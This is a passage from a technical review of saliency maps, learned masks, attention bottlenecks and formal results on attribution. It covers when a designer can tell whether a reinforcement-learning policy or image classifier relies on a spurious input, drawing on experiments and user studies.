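4. Pass the coordinates of their ten centres to a small controller with a memory, which picks the action.

The controller receives 20 numbers, none of which describe colour or shape. Selecting the top ten has no useful gradient, so the researchers trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm. This was practical because the whole agent has only 3,667 parameters.

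Discarded patches can still affect the action, even with this bottleneck. All 529 patches contribute weight in step 2, so a change in a discarded patch can alter which ten are selected. The map shows everything that reaches the controller but leaves out part of what determined the selection.

The researchers then changed the look of the racing game and tested the agents over 100 episodes without retraining. For comparison, they used a PPO agent, an agent trained with a genetic algorithm, and a "world model" agent, which first learns to compress and predict the frames.

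| Mean score | Original | Shifted colours | Black side bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-patch agent | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |

The ten-patch agent lost little in any of the altered games. It also did well in Doom, where its mean score fell from 1,125 to 934 with higher walls and stayed above 1,000 with a new floor or a block of text on the screen. However, it differs from the agents it was compared with in size, training method and the kind of information its controller receives, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that their changes favoured attention-based methods, because the important objects stayed the same.

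The agent failed under harsher changes. When the researchers drew a second lane beside the real one, it crossed over and drove there. When they replaced the grass with online videos, it stopped at a cat with a white belly. With random noise as the background, its score fell to −58.

They also trained a new agent from scratch in the noisy game. It selected only patches of noise, yet it scored 577 on average with ten patches and 660 with twenty. This is likely because the noise filled only the background, so the controller could use the positions of the noisy patches to infer where the road was not. A designer who saw a map of the selected patches might conclude that the policy relied on meaningless noise and mask the background, which would remove the policy's information about the road.

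In Doom, the agent often selected the portrait of the player's character in the panel at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller used it as a fixed point for judging the distance to the fireballs. Their map can't confirm this, and they didn't report a test that removes the portrait.

A recent successor, *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025), keeps the selection but replaces the square patches with image segments. In Doom Take Cover, an agent limited to one segment did about as well after 1,000 generations of evolution as a patch-based agent, which had peaked after 700. With ten segments and some further adjustments, the new agent scored 1,193 points by generation 700, significantly more than the patch-based agent. Segments are also more practical for a designer, since it is easier to decide whether to mask a fireball than a 7-pixel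 square that covers part of one.

### Masks learned after training

Attention has to be part of the network before training, which rules it out for a policy that already exists. Shi, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features*, instead train a second network, SSINet, to explain a finished policy. They freeze the policy f, record 50,000 of its observations s with the actions a that it chose, and train SSINet to produce a mask g(s) with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens the pixels with low numbers. SSINet learns by minimizing

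L = ½ ‖f(g(s) ⊙ s) − a‖² + α‖g(s)‖₁

added up over the recorded examples. The first term is small if the policy chooses the same action from the masked image as from the full one. The second term adds up the mask, so it penalizes every pixel that stays visible, and α sets the size of the penalty. The result should be the smallest region that reproduces the policy's actions.

The smallest mask can omit an input the policy is able to use when two inputs are interchangeable. For the Pong policy u = max(b, e), the logit is 3 whether the mask keeps the ball, the paddle or both, so the smallest mask keeps only one of them. If the designer then removes that input, the policy still works the same way using the other.

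*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case with a method called VisionMask, which also runs the policy on the part of the image that the mask hides. VisionMask penalizes the mask unless the policy then treats all actions as about equally likely. If the mask kept the ball and hid the paddle, the policy would still favor some actions based on the hidden part, so the mask has to include both to avoid the penalty.

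Learned masks also share the replacement problem of other perturbation methods. SSINet turns hidden pixels black. Zuo and colleagues found that their agents were sensitive to black and to blurring, and chose a different constant replacement value for each game.

The policy chose its original action 91 per cent of the time when given VisionMask's masked versions of test frames from Super Mario Bros. The figure was 81 per cent for RISE, which hides random areas, and 17 per cent for the blur method. In the driving game Enduro, VisionMask and RISE scored 91 and 90 per cent respectively. This comparison favours VisionMask because it is trained to reproduce the action from a masked image, while a blur map only ranks the parts of the frame.

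The masks can also help in choosing what to change in an experiment. In one Mario frame, VisionMask highlighted two piranha plants as the reason for moving left. When the researchers covered the plants, the agent jumped right instead. The few reported examples of this kind show that the highlighted regions influenced the agent's action in those frames, but they provide little evidence of how often the masks are right.

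### When the mask moves to the grass

Shi and colleagues tested SSINet in Duckietown, a driving simulator in which the car earns reward for staying in the right-hand lane. They trained the policy on one map and drove it on ten. On nine of them, the policy earned more reward with the masked image than with the full one. The same actions would have earned the same reward, so the masks must have changed some actions, apparently for the better. The policy may have been reacting to parts of the background that the masks hid.

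On two unfamiliar maps, the car got stuck at a left turn surrounded by grass and a lake. Just before that, the mask had moved from the white line at the edge of the road to the lake and grass. Shi and colleagues call this attention shift and use it to explain the failure. But SSINet also learned its masks on the training map, so the bend was as new to SSINet as to the policy. The mask may have moved because the policy had started to rely on the grass or because SSINet had failed. Checking whether the masked image still produced the policy's original actions at the bend would help distinguish these explanations.

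The original title called the highlighted regions causal features. The journal version calls them "interpretable features", as Duckietown's *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Visual Policies* records, and its abstract no longer includes the promise of causal explanations. The new wording is more accurate because the method finds a region that is enough to reproduce the actions but doesn't show whether the task requires it.

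### Matching actions or matching rewards

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), three of whom had worked on SSINet, criticise its central principle in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that an explanation should preserve reward instead of exact actions, because reward is the agent's goal. For example, suppose a car can avoid a collision by steering left by either 0.12 or 0.15. Both manoeuvres succeed, but a mask that has to reproduce 0.12 exactly may include details that don't affect the outcome.

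RL-in-RL looks for a small mask under which the policy earns the same reward as it does without one. The environment provides the reward but no gradient, so the method trains the mask by reinforcement learning too. The standard version compares only the next step's reward, and an extension compares the total over several steps.

In Duckietown, the two principles gave different masks for the same policy. The action-matching mask kept the left white line, the middle yellow line and the right white line. The reward-matching mask usually kept only the right white line. Yang and colleagues then removed each line from the road and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. The policy earned about as much reward without the yellow line, slightly less without the left line, and far less without the right line. They conclude that the yellow line was redundant and that action matching had highlighted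 it by mistake.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported for the roads they tested, but the second half doesn't follow. Another of their experiments suggests that the policy used the yellow line. The masked policy matched the original policy's actions less closely when they removed the line, and more closely when they added two more yellow lines. The simplest explanation is that the line affects the exact steering angle but not the reward. If so, the action-matching mask correctly included it.

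The researchers also retrained the policy on a road without the yellow line, and action matching still highlighted the line. They take this as proof of a false attribution, because the new policy had never seen the line. But a network can respond to things that were absent from its training, and a policy that had learned to follow white lines might well react to a yellow one. Comparing the retrained policy's actions on the same road with and without the line would show whether it responds to the line.

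Action matching therefore estimates which inputs the policy uses, while reward matching comes closer to estimating which of them it needs. Action matching is the better starting point for finding spurious inputs, because a reward-matching mask can leave out a shortcut that has not yet reduced the reward. An input that appears in the action-matching mask but not in the reward-matching mask, like the yellow line, is a good candidate for removal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the two principles could complement each other, and they concede that action matching is better for predicting what an agent will do.

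Reward matching and action matching performed similarly in the Atari tests. Playing from masked images alone, the policy scored 2,802 in Enduro with reward matching and 2,755 with action matching, compared with 1,741 with blur maps and 820 with gradient maps. In Space Invaders, action matching scored 740 and reward matching 738.

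## Formal results on removable inputs and on importance scores

Researchers have worked out conditions under which a designer can delete an input without lowering the best achievable reward. Others have studied importance scores mathematically and found that some of the most popular ones aren't enough on their own to establish whether a policy relies on an input.

### Inputs that an optimal policy can ignore

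Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, call a group of inputs policy irrelevant if some optimal policy ignores it. Let Y be the inputs to delete and X the inputs to keep. Y is irrelevant in situation s if a single action a is optimal in every situation s′ that has the same X as s:

∃a such that, for all these s′ and all actions a′, Q*(s′, a) ≥ Q*(s′, a′)

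Q* is the action value for an agent that acts optimally from then on. If the condition holds in every situation, the best policy without Y gets as much reward as the best policy with it.

An input can be irrelevant in some situations and not in others. In a taxi task like the one described earlier, the passenger's destination doesn't matter until the passenger is in the taxi. Jong and Stone trained 25 agents separately and ran a statistical test on their learned action values. With the passenger waiting at one corner, the results were consistent with the destination being irrelevant wherever the taxi was. With the passenger on board, the test rejected irrelevance everywhere except in four cells where driving north was optimal for every destination. A designer who looked only at the start of each trip would delete an input that matters once the passenger is on board.

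Inputs that are each irrelevant on their own may not be irrelevant together. If an observation contains two copies of a necessary input, either copy can be removed, but not both. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are such a pair as long as the opponent follows the ball perfectly. A designer who wants to delete several inputs therefore has to test them as a group.

Removing an input may also prevent an agent from learning the best policy, even when that policy doesn't need the input. Jong and Stone show this with a two-step task. At the first step, action A gives a reward of 0 and leads to a rich state, where both actions give 3. Action B gives 1 and leads to a poor state, where A gives 0 and B gives 1. The input Y shows which of these two states the agent is in. The best policy is A and then B, which gives a total reward of 3 and doesn't require Y. Without Y, however, a standard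 learning algorithm treats the rich and poor states as one and gives them the same value. The agent then chooses B at the first step for its higher immediate reward and gets a total of 2.

A lower score after deleting an input and retraining therefore does not prove that the task needs the input. Jong and Stone addressed this by letting the agent ignore Y only within sub-policies that it could choose or decline, while the overall policy kept the full observation. On larger taxi maps with new walls, these agents learned much faster than agents without the sub-policies.

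### Checking an input on a diagram

Testing for policy irrelevance requires good estimates of the optimal action values, so someone has to solve the task with all its inputs first. Influence diagrams avoid this step, but the designer has to know which variables depend on which. Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001), in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, draw random variables as circles, decisions as squares and rewards as diamonds. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the decision maker knows that variable when deciding, so removing an input means erasing its arrow.

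*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a university that predicts its applicants' grades. In the paper's diagram, an applicant's race affects which high school they attended, the high school affects the quality of their education, and their education affects their grade. Arrows run from high school and gender to the decision, which is the predicted grade. The reward is accuracy, which depends on the predicted grade and the real one. Gender has no effect on the real grade.

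An observation X is nonrequisite, and therefore safe to delete, if it carries no further information about the reward once the decision and the other observations are known. In symbols,

X ⊥ U | (observations other than X, and D)

where D is the decision, U stands for the rewards that D can affect, and ⊥ means that the diagram guarantees independence. To check this, one traces every path between X and U, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and looks for a variable that blocks it:

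- In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, the path is blocked if B is known.
- In a collision A → B ← C, the path is blocked unless B, or something that B affects, is known.

The only path from gender to accuracy goes through the predicted grade, which is known, so gender is nonrequisite. High school has an open path to accuracy through education and the real grade, so it may be useful.

Everitt and colleagues prove that this test is complete for a single decision, meaning that it finds every useless observation that the diagram alone can identify. The test can therefore justify deleting an input, but an input it doesn't identify as useless may still be useless in a particular task, because the diagram shows which variables are connected but not how strongly.

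Deleting one input can also make another useful. In the full diagram, an applicant's race would not improve the prediction, because high school already provides all the information about the grade that race could. If the university removes high school to stop race from influencing predictions, race becomes useful, and the predictor would then use any remaining input correlated with race. The same problem arises in Sonic if a designer masks the timer but leaves the moving clouds visible.

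### When the other inputs are not enough

A hypothetical pig-breeding example in Lauritzen and Nilsson's paper shows why old information can remain useful. A vet tests a pig for a disease every month. The test is positive for 80 per cent of ill pigs and negative for 90 per cent of healthy ones. One pig in ten is ill at the start. Without treatment, a healthy pig has a 20 per cent chance of being ill the next month, and an ill pig has a 90 per cent chance of staying ill. The first result helps to determine whether the pig is ill in the second month only because the second test can be wrong. If an untreated pig tests positive in the second month, the probability that it is ill is 90 per cent if the first test was also positive and 69 per cent if the first test was negative.

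The dashboard brake light can be useful for the same reason. If a pedestrian has just disappeared behind a parked van, the lit brake light is evidence that something was on the road a moment ago. The light adds nothing if the camera always shows every hazard and the policy also receives the car's speed. So whether a designer can delete the light depends on how well the policy's other inputs, including its memory, show what is on the road.

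Most policies make many decisions in a row. For this case, *Evaluating Influence Diagrams Using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen) converts a diagram into a simpler one that keeps only the requisite information. The test has to run repeatedly, because deleting one useless arrow can make another useless. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) proves that this procedure is complete if the agent remembers the important past observations. The proof doesn't cover the agent's memory of its own past decisions, which the test can mark as requisite even when they are worthless. For agents that forget important observations, *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) proves only part of the corresponding result. The unproved part concerns useless inputs that a test might overlook, so this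 gap doesn't make the test's recommended deletions less safe.

A wrong diagram is a more serious problem. The deletion test requires the diagram to be right about which variables are independent, though the arrows don't have to be causal. Everitt and colleagues point out that much of the structure often follows from how the designers built the agent and its objective, and that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a diagram. Drawing a useful diagram of individual pixels also seems infeasible, so in practice the designer first has to identify objects.

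### A sensor that predicts nothing and should stay

An input can be statistically unrelated to the information a policy needs and still be unsafe to delete. Suppose a robot's policy needs s, the robot's distance from a wall minus the average distance. The robot's rangefinder reads x₁ = s + n, where n is an error caused by vibration, and a second sensor reads only the vibration, x₂ = n. The variables s and n are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

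With both sensors, the robot can compute x₁ − x₂ = s exactly. With the rangefinder alone, an estimate of the form wx₁ has a mean squared error of (1 − w)² + w², which reaches its minimum of 0.5 at w = ½. Deleting x₂ therefore raises the error from 0 to 0.5, even though x₂ is uncorrelated with the distance.

The diagram test handles this case correctly. The distance and the vibration both affect x₁, which makes it a collider, and because the robot observes x₁, the path from x₂ to the distance is open. This means the robot can use the vibration to work out how much of the rangefinder's reading is error.

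Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading. They suggest that lighting and weather can be suppressors in images.

Many scoring methods give suppressors a nonzero score. For the robot's rule x₁ − x₂, suppose that s = 1 and n = 2, so the sensors read 3 and 2, and that both quantities are normally distributed:

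| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, independent sampling | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley value, conditional sampling | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Covariance with the distance | 1 | 0 |

Haufe and colleagues regard these scores for x₂ as a fault because they want a method to give an input a nonzero score only if the input is statistically associated with the target. They list gradients, Shapley values and several other popular methods that violate this requirement. Their objection is sound if the user is a scientist looking for variables related to a disease, but the high score is correct for a designer who wants to know what the policy uses. The danger is that the designer will mistake a high-scoring input that has nothing to do with distance for a shortcut and mask it.

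Association with the target is still worth measuring alongside the importance score. A high score with zero association suggests a suppressor, while a shortcut has to be associated with the right action in training, alone or in combination with other inputs. For example, if the right action is to brake when exactly one of two warning lights is on, and each light is on half the time independently of the other, neither light alone is associated with braking, but the two together determine the right action.

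In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) distinguish suppression from confounding, in which an unobserved common cause links an input to the target, as with the blue sky and the dry road. The model can lose accuracy if that link changes, whereas suppression often helps. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that common scoring methods don't separate suppression from confounding. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues also tested whether scores reflect what a model has learned or just what stands out in the image.

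The robot example also casts doubt on a general claim by da Costa Cunha and colleagues, who write that a policy that focuses only on causal predictors is inherently robust to distribution shift. This principle would seem to exclude the vibration sensor, which has no effect on the distance. Yet if the variance of the vibration rises from 1 to 4, the rule x₁ − x₂, which uses the sensor, still has no error, while the error of x₁/2, which ignores it, rises from 0.5 to 1.25. Using the sensor does harm only under a different change, such as when it breaks and outputs unrelated noise. If that noise has variance 1, the error of x₁ − x₂ becomes 2, worse than always guessing the average distance. Whether the input is spurious therefore depends on which of these changes the designer expects.

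Different interventions on a suppressor can give different results. Shaking the robot harder tests whether vibration in the world affects the policy's behaviour. It changes both readings equally and leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged, so the policy seems to ignore vibration. Overwriting only the vibration reading tests whether the policy uses that input, and this does change the output.

### Different policies with the same score

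In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on what importance scores can reveal when the method that produces them is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the current input.

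The proof uses four policies that observe only the brightness b of a lamp, currently 0.8. The baseline is b = 0, and the designer wants to know whether the output changes if b moves by up to 0.1.

| Policy | Output at b = 0 | Output for b from 0.7 to 0.9 | Score at b = 0.8 | Does a small change in b matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| B | 0 | b − 0.8 | 0 | Yes |
| C | −1 | 0 | 1 | No |
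| D | −1 | b − 0.8 | 1 | Yes |

By completeness, the score equals the output at b = 0.8 minus the output at b = 0. Any rule based only on the score must treat A and B alike, because both score 0. If the rule flags a score of 0 as reliance with probability h, it is right about B with probability h and about A with probability 1 − h. These probabilities add up to 1, so the rule does no better than a coin toss. Linearity extends the argument to policies with many inputs, because if a policy depends only on b, b gets the same score however many other inputs the policy receives.

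The theorem also requires that the class of possible models include policies like these four, which ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can represent, and that the baseline include values outside the range the designer is asking about. Under these conditions, the designer can't tell from a zero or high score whether the policy relies on a suspected input.

This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce networks like B and C. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tables of data and three image collections. They tested whether scores could identify the inputs that most affected the output when changed by up to 10 per cent of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two related methods did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to chance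 on images. None of the networks was a reinforcement learning policy, and the image tests changed single pixels, which is very different from testing whether an agent uses a timer.

The theorem also leaves out some questions that matter to designers, such as how a policy's output differs between a brake light being on and its baseline value of "off". If the light is the policy's only input, the score equals this difference. With more inputs, the score can mislead. For example, consider a policy that brakes when exactly one of two lights is on. If both lights are on and the baseline is both off, each light adds 1 to the output when it is switched on first and subtracts 1 when it is switched on second, so both Shapley values are 0. Yet switching off either light would make the car brake.

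The theorem doesn't cover blur scores, learned masks or attention weights because they aren't complete and linear. They may still be unreliable, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that nobody has established mathematically when perturbation methods work. When inputs are correlated, the theorem also doesn't cover Shapley values with conditional sampling, because they aren't linear in the theorem's sense, but they can assign importance to inputs that the policy ignores.

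A designer can't easily avoid this problem by choosing another attribution method with similar guarantees. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual axioms for these methods tend to force similar scores. If so, agreement between two such methods is weak evidence that either is right.

### Changing the input and running the policy

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: state exactly what one wants to know about the model, then run it on changed inputs. To find out whether the output responds to an input, one picks n random values of that input within the range of interest, keeps the rest fixed, and reports reliance if any of the outputs changes by more than a threshold ε. This never raises a false alarm. If δ is the largest change in the input and the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, the probability of detecting real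 reliance is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

When L = 1, five runs of a search have a 92 per cent chance of finding an input change of at most 5 per cent that changes the output by 1 per cent.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can vary independently. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs, as many as are needed to make 78 of the blur maps described earlier. A designer who already suspects a particular object can avoid most of these runs by changing the whole object, for example by setting the Sonic timer to a few different times. Saliency maps can still help the designer choose which object to change.

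### Rankings that change when the policy is retrained

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be at once faithful to each model, stable from one trained model to the next, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. The proof requires only that different models can perform equally well while relying on different inputs.

The Pong policies u = 2b and u = 2e, for example, play identically in training, so one training run might produce the policy that uses the ball and the next might produce the one that uses the opponent's paddle. A faithful ranking puts the ball first for the first policy and the paddle first for the second, so it isn't stable. A stable ranking that puts either input first is wrong about one of the policies.

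*The Attribution Impossibility* proposes averaging the scores over many trained models. The average scores for the ball and the paddle then tend to become equal, and the variance of each average is inversely proportional to the number of models. Equal scores are not much help to a designer repairing one policy, because that policy may use only the paddle. The average is more useful for predicting what a newly trained policy might rely on, including one trained after the designer has removed another input.

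## Tests with a known spurious input and with human readers

The formal results show that importance scores can mislead, but not how often they do. To measure how often, researchers need a network whose shortcut they already know. They usually get one by training a network on data to which they have added a feature that gives away the right answer. They then check whether the network's saliency maps highlight that feature.

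### Why planting a cue gives ground truth

If a map of an ordinary Sonic agent highlights the timer, the map is hard to verify because it may be the only evidence that the agent uses the timer. With a planted cue, the experimenter can get separate evidence by adding the cue to an image or removing it, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the network's output changes.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, quantified this check with a "spurious score" for image classifiers. One of their cues was a hospital tag pasted onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To compute the score, they took untagged X-rays that the network did not classify as "pre-puberty", added the tag, and counted how often the network switched to that class. If it switched for 180 of 200 X-rays,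 for example, the score would be 0.9. They counted a network as reliant on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

Without such a check, a map that doesn't highlight the cue could mean that the method failed or that the network never learned the cue. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) adds that images with the planted cue should still look natural. The two requirements are hard to meet together because a cue strong enough for a network to learn reliably may also be unusually easy for a person to spot on a map.

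### Hint pixels in Atari games

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues planted a cue in three Atari games:

1. They took a strong "expert" agent and found its most probable action in each frame.
2. They encoded that action in a few hint pixels at the top of the frame, one for each possible action. In a game with four actions, the intensities 0, 1, 0, 0 would stand for the second action.
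3. They trained an "overfit" agent to predict the expert's policy from these frames.
4. They trained a control agent in the same way, but gave its hint pixels random values.

The overfit agent could read the answer from the hints alone, while the control agent had to learn from the game itself. The researchers stopped training after three million frames, when every agent scored at or above the human baseline. They couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the agents' blur maps differed clearly in all three games.

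The control agents also received hint pixels in the same place, so the presence of extra pixels can't explain why the maps differed.

It was still an easy test. The agents learned by imitation, and the hint encoded the output they had to learn. Reinforcement learning provides no such output. An input like the Sonic timer only tends to occur with good actions, and the agent has to discover this by trial and error, so it may rely on the timer weakly or only at certain moments. The hints were also small, sharp dots, which blurring changes much more than it changes a plain background. The experimenters knew where to look and compared the maps by eye. They didn't report how the overfit agents played when the hints were wrong or missing, which would have measured how heavily the agents relied on them.

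### A survey of 31 students

Greydanus and colleagues then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout and answered multiple-choice questions, then repeated this with saliency maps drawn over the videos. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
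| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of people supporting the overfit agent fell from 15 to 8, and the number supporting the control agent rose from 11 to 18. Students who changed their answer generally explained that the overfit agent was concentrating on "the green dots".

Participants also said what they thought each agent mainly used to make its decisions. For the overfit agent, 67.7 per cent named the ball before seeing the maps, and the same share named the hint pixels afterwards. For the control agent, the share who named the ball fell from 41.9 to 32.3 per cent, probably because its maps highlighted the ball, the paddle and the bricks together.

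The survey is imperfect evidence that maps expose shortcuts. All the students saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched them twice, so the second viewing may account for part of the change. The students could also compare the overfit agent with a matched agent free of the shortcut, whereas a designer usually has only one agent. Even with these advantages, about a quarter of the students still preferred the overfit agent after seeing its maps.

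### Reading the maps of weak agents

Greydanus and colleagues also used saliency maps to examine agents that played badly. Their training method never reached human scores in Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite or Enduro, and they found possible reasons in the maps.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player avoids ghosts and eats dots along the corridors of a maze, which changes how the corridors look. The maps of several partly trained agents highlighted these corridors but neither the ghosts nor the player's own figure. The researchers concluded that the agents were using the corridors as a proxy for their own position. They also looked into why the agents ignored the ghosts and found that the reward for being caught was zero. An agent that was caught lost its future points but received no immediate penalty, so it had little direct incentive to track ghosts. Masking the corridors would have removed the agents' evidence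 of their own position without fixing this flaw in the reward.

In Frostbite, where the player leaps between platforms, the map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen when the agent should have been tracking the platform it was about to land on. In Enduro, the map highlighted distant mountains and missed a nearby car. The researchers presume that the agent was steering by the mountains. If so, the mountains may be useful, and the failure to highlight the car is more worrying.

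These readings are plausible but untested, since the paper doesn't report retraining after correcting the reward or hiding the mountains. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveys claims based on saliency maps and presents a way to test them by changing the game.

Rosynski and colleagues did follow up on a similar clue, an empty gradient map from an agent that failed to learn. They examined the gradients layer by layer and found that learning stopped at a set of bidirectional layers, which process a sequence both forwards and backwards. When they replaced these with LSTM layers, a common type of network memory, the agent began to learn immediately. As in Ms. Pac-Man, the map led to a fault unrelated to any superfluous input.

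### When the reader does not know the cue

A designer often doesn't know which shortcuts to look for. The main studies of this harder problem date from 2020 and 2022 and use image classifiers instead of policies.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network named the matching animal for 97 per cent of backgrounds with no animal, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background. They compared the maps from 15 methods with a reference map of the background, and the similarity scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. With a simpler reference that gave the whole background equal weight, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08.

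People made less use of the maps than these scores might suggest. In the same paper, 54 participants played the part of quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw images of dogs with the network's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. The median ratings for three types of map were:

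| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of an image. Most participants noticed that the maps for the network that relied on backgrounds didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the network. They rejected the network with wrong labels more firmly, mostly because of its predictions. The actions of a policy that relies on a shortcut won't reveal the problem in this way as long as the shortcut works.

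In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues turned to cues that the reader doesn't know about. Besides the hospital tag, they planted a striped pattern and a blurred background. They compared networks that relied on a cue with normal ones in three ways:

- They checked whether the reliant network's maps highlighted the cue on images that contained it. This is the situation of a designer who already suspects the cue. The maps worked for the tag and the stripes but less well for the blur.
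- They checked whether the two networks' maps differed on images without the cue. If they look alike, inspecting ordinary images gives no warning. None of the methods conclusively revealed the problem.
- They checked whether the normal network's maps also highlighted the cue on images that contained it. Saliency methods were prone to this kind of false alarm.

They then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, and told only some of them which cues to watch for. None of the explanations helped the uninformed participants detect the problem. Among those who knew the cues, only concept activation helped, and only for visible cues. This method measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines in advance. Saliency maps did not help either group. Adebayo and colleagues recommend that designers who want to confirm a suspected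 cue compute saliency maps on inputs that contain it, for the output it is supposed to favour.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give a simple example of why the choice of images matters. They put a red square in the corner of every training image of a sheep but not in images of cows. The network learned to look for the square and often classified sheep without one as cows. For such a sheep, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the animal, since there was no square in the image to highlight. Bacha and George found the shortcut by looking at the training data instead:

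1. They computed how each training image and the misclassified image would each change the network's weights in a further training step.
2. They selected the training images whose changes pointed in the most similar direction. These were sheep with red squares.
3. They computed how much each pixel of these training images affected the similarity. The resulting map highlighted the square.

A cue that appears only occasionally may be absent from the frames a designer inspects, whereas a game timer is visible in every frame. If a cue is visible in 20 frames of a 2,000-frame video, a designer who inspects ten random frames has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* criticizes user studies that show people only images with the fault, because this assumes that someone has already picked the right images.

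*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the cue is unknown and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective. But even if the explanations contain the necessary information, people may not notice it.

### Marks that carry no information

False alarms are especially likely if maps tend to highlight whatever stands out in an image. Clark and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, some with a translucent watermark. They trained one group of classifiers with the watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, a second with it on half of each, and a third without it. They then tested each group on all three kinds of data. Each result below is the probability, averaged over 25 networks, that a network rates a random dog photo as more dog-like than a random cat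 photo.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% / 20% | Tested with 50% / 50% | Tested with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50% of both | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first group's performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark stopped predicting the animal, which shows that this group had learned a shortcut. A useful saliency method should therefore give the watermark much more importance in the first group than in the second.

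Clark and colleagues tried five methods, including integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction back through the network and divides it among the inputs. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whichever group the network belonged to. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio. In a comparison of the first two groups, the training data explained only 2 to 3 per cent. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, also highlighted the watermark.

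So these methods highlight a visible mark even when it carries no information about the right answer. A designer who sees a watermark highlighted on one of their maps learns very little about whether the network uses it as a shortcut.

Part of the reason is that some methods depend on how the pixels are encoded as numbers. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The classifiers performed about as well as before, but gradient-based SHAP and one LRP variant now gave the watermark, which brightens the image, less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients, which multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and a baseline, showed the same reversal in the two groups that had trained with watermarks. If the baseline is zero, a pixel with a value of 0.9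 gets nine times the score of a pixel with a value of 0.1 and the same average gradient, and inverting the encoding swaps the two values.

A second experiment, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, gave similar results for overall brightness. Four of the five methods assigned brightness more importance in brighter images, whether or not it had predicted the class in training.

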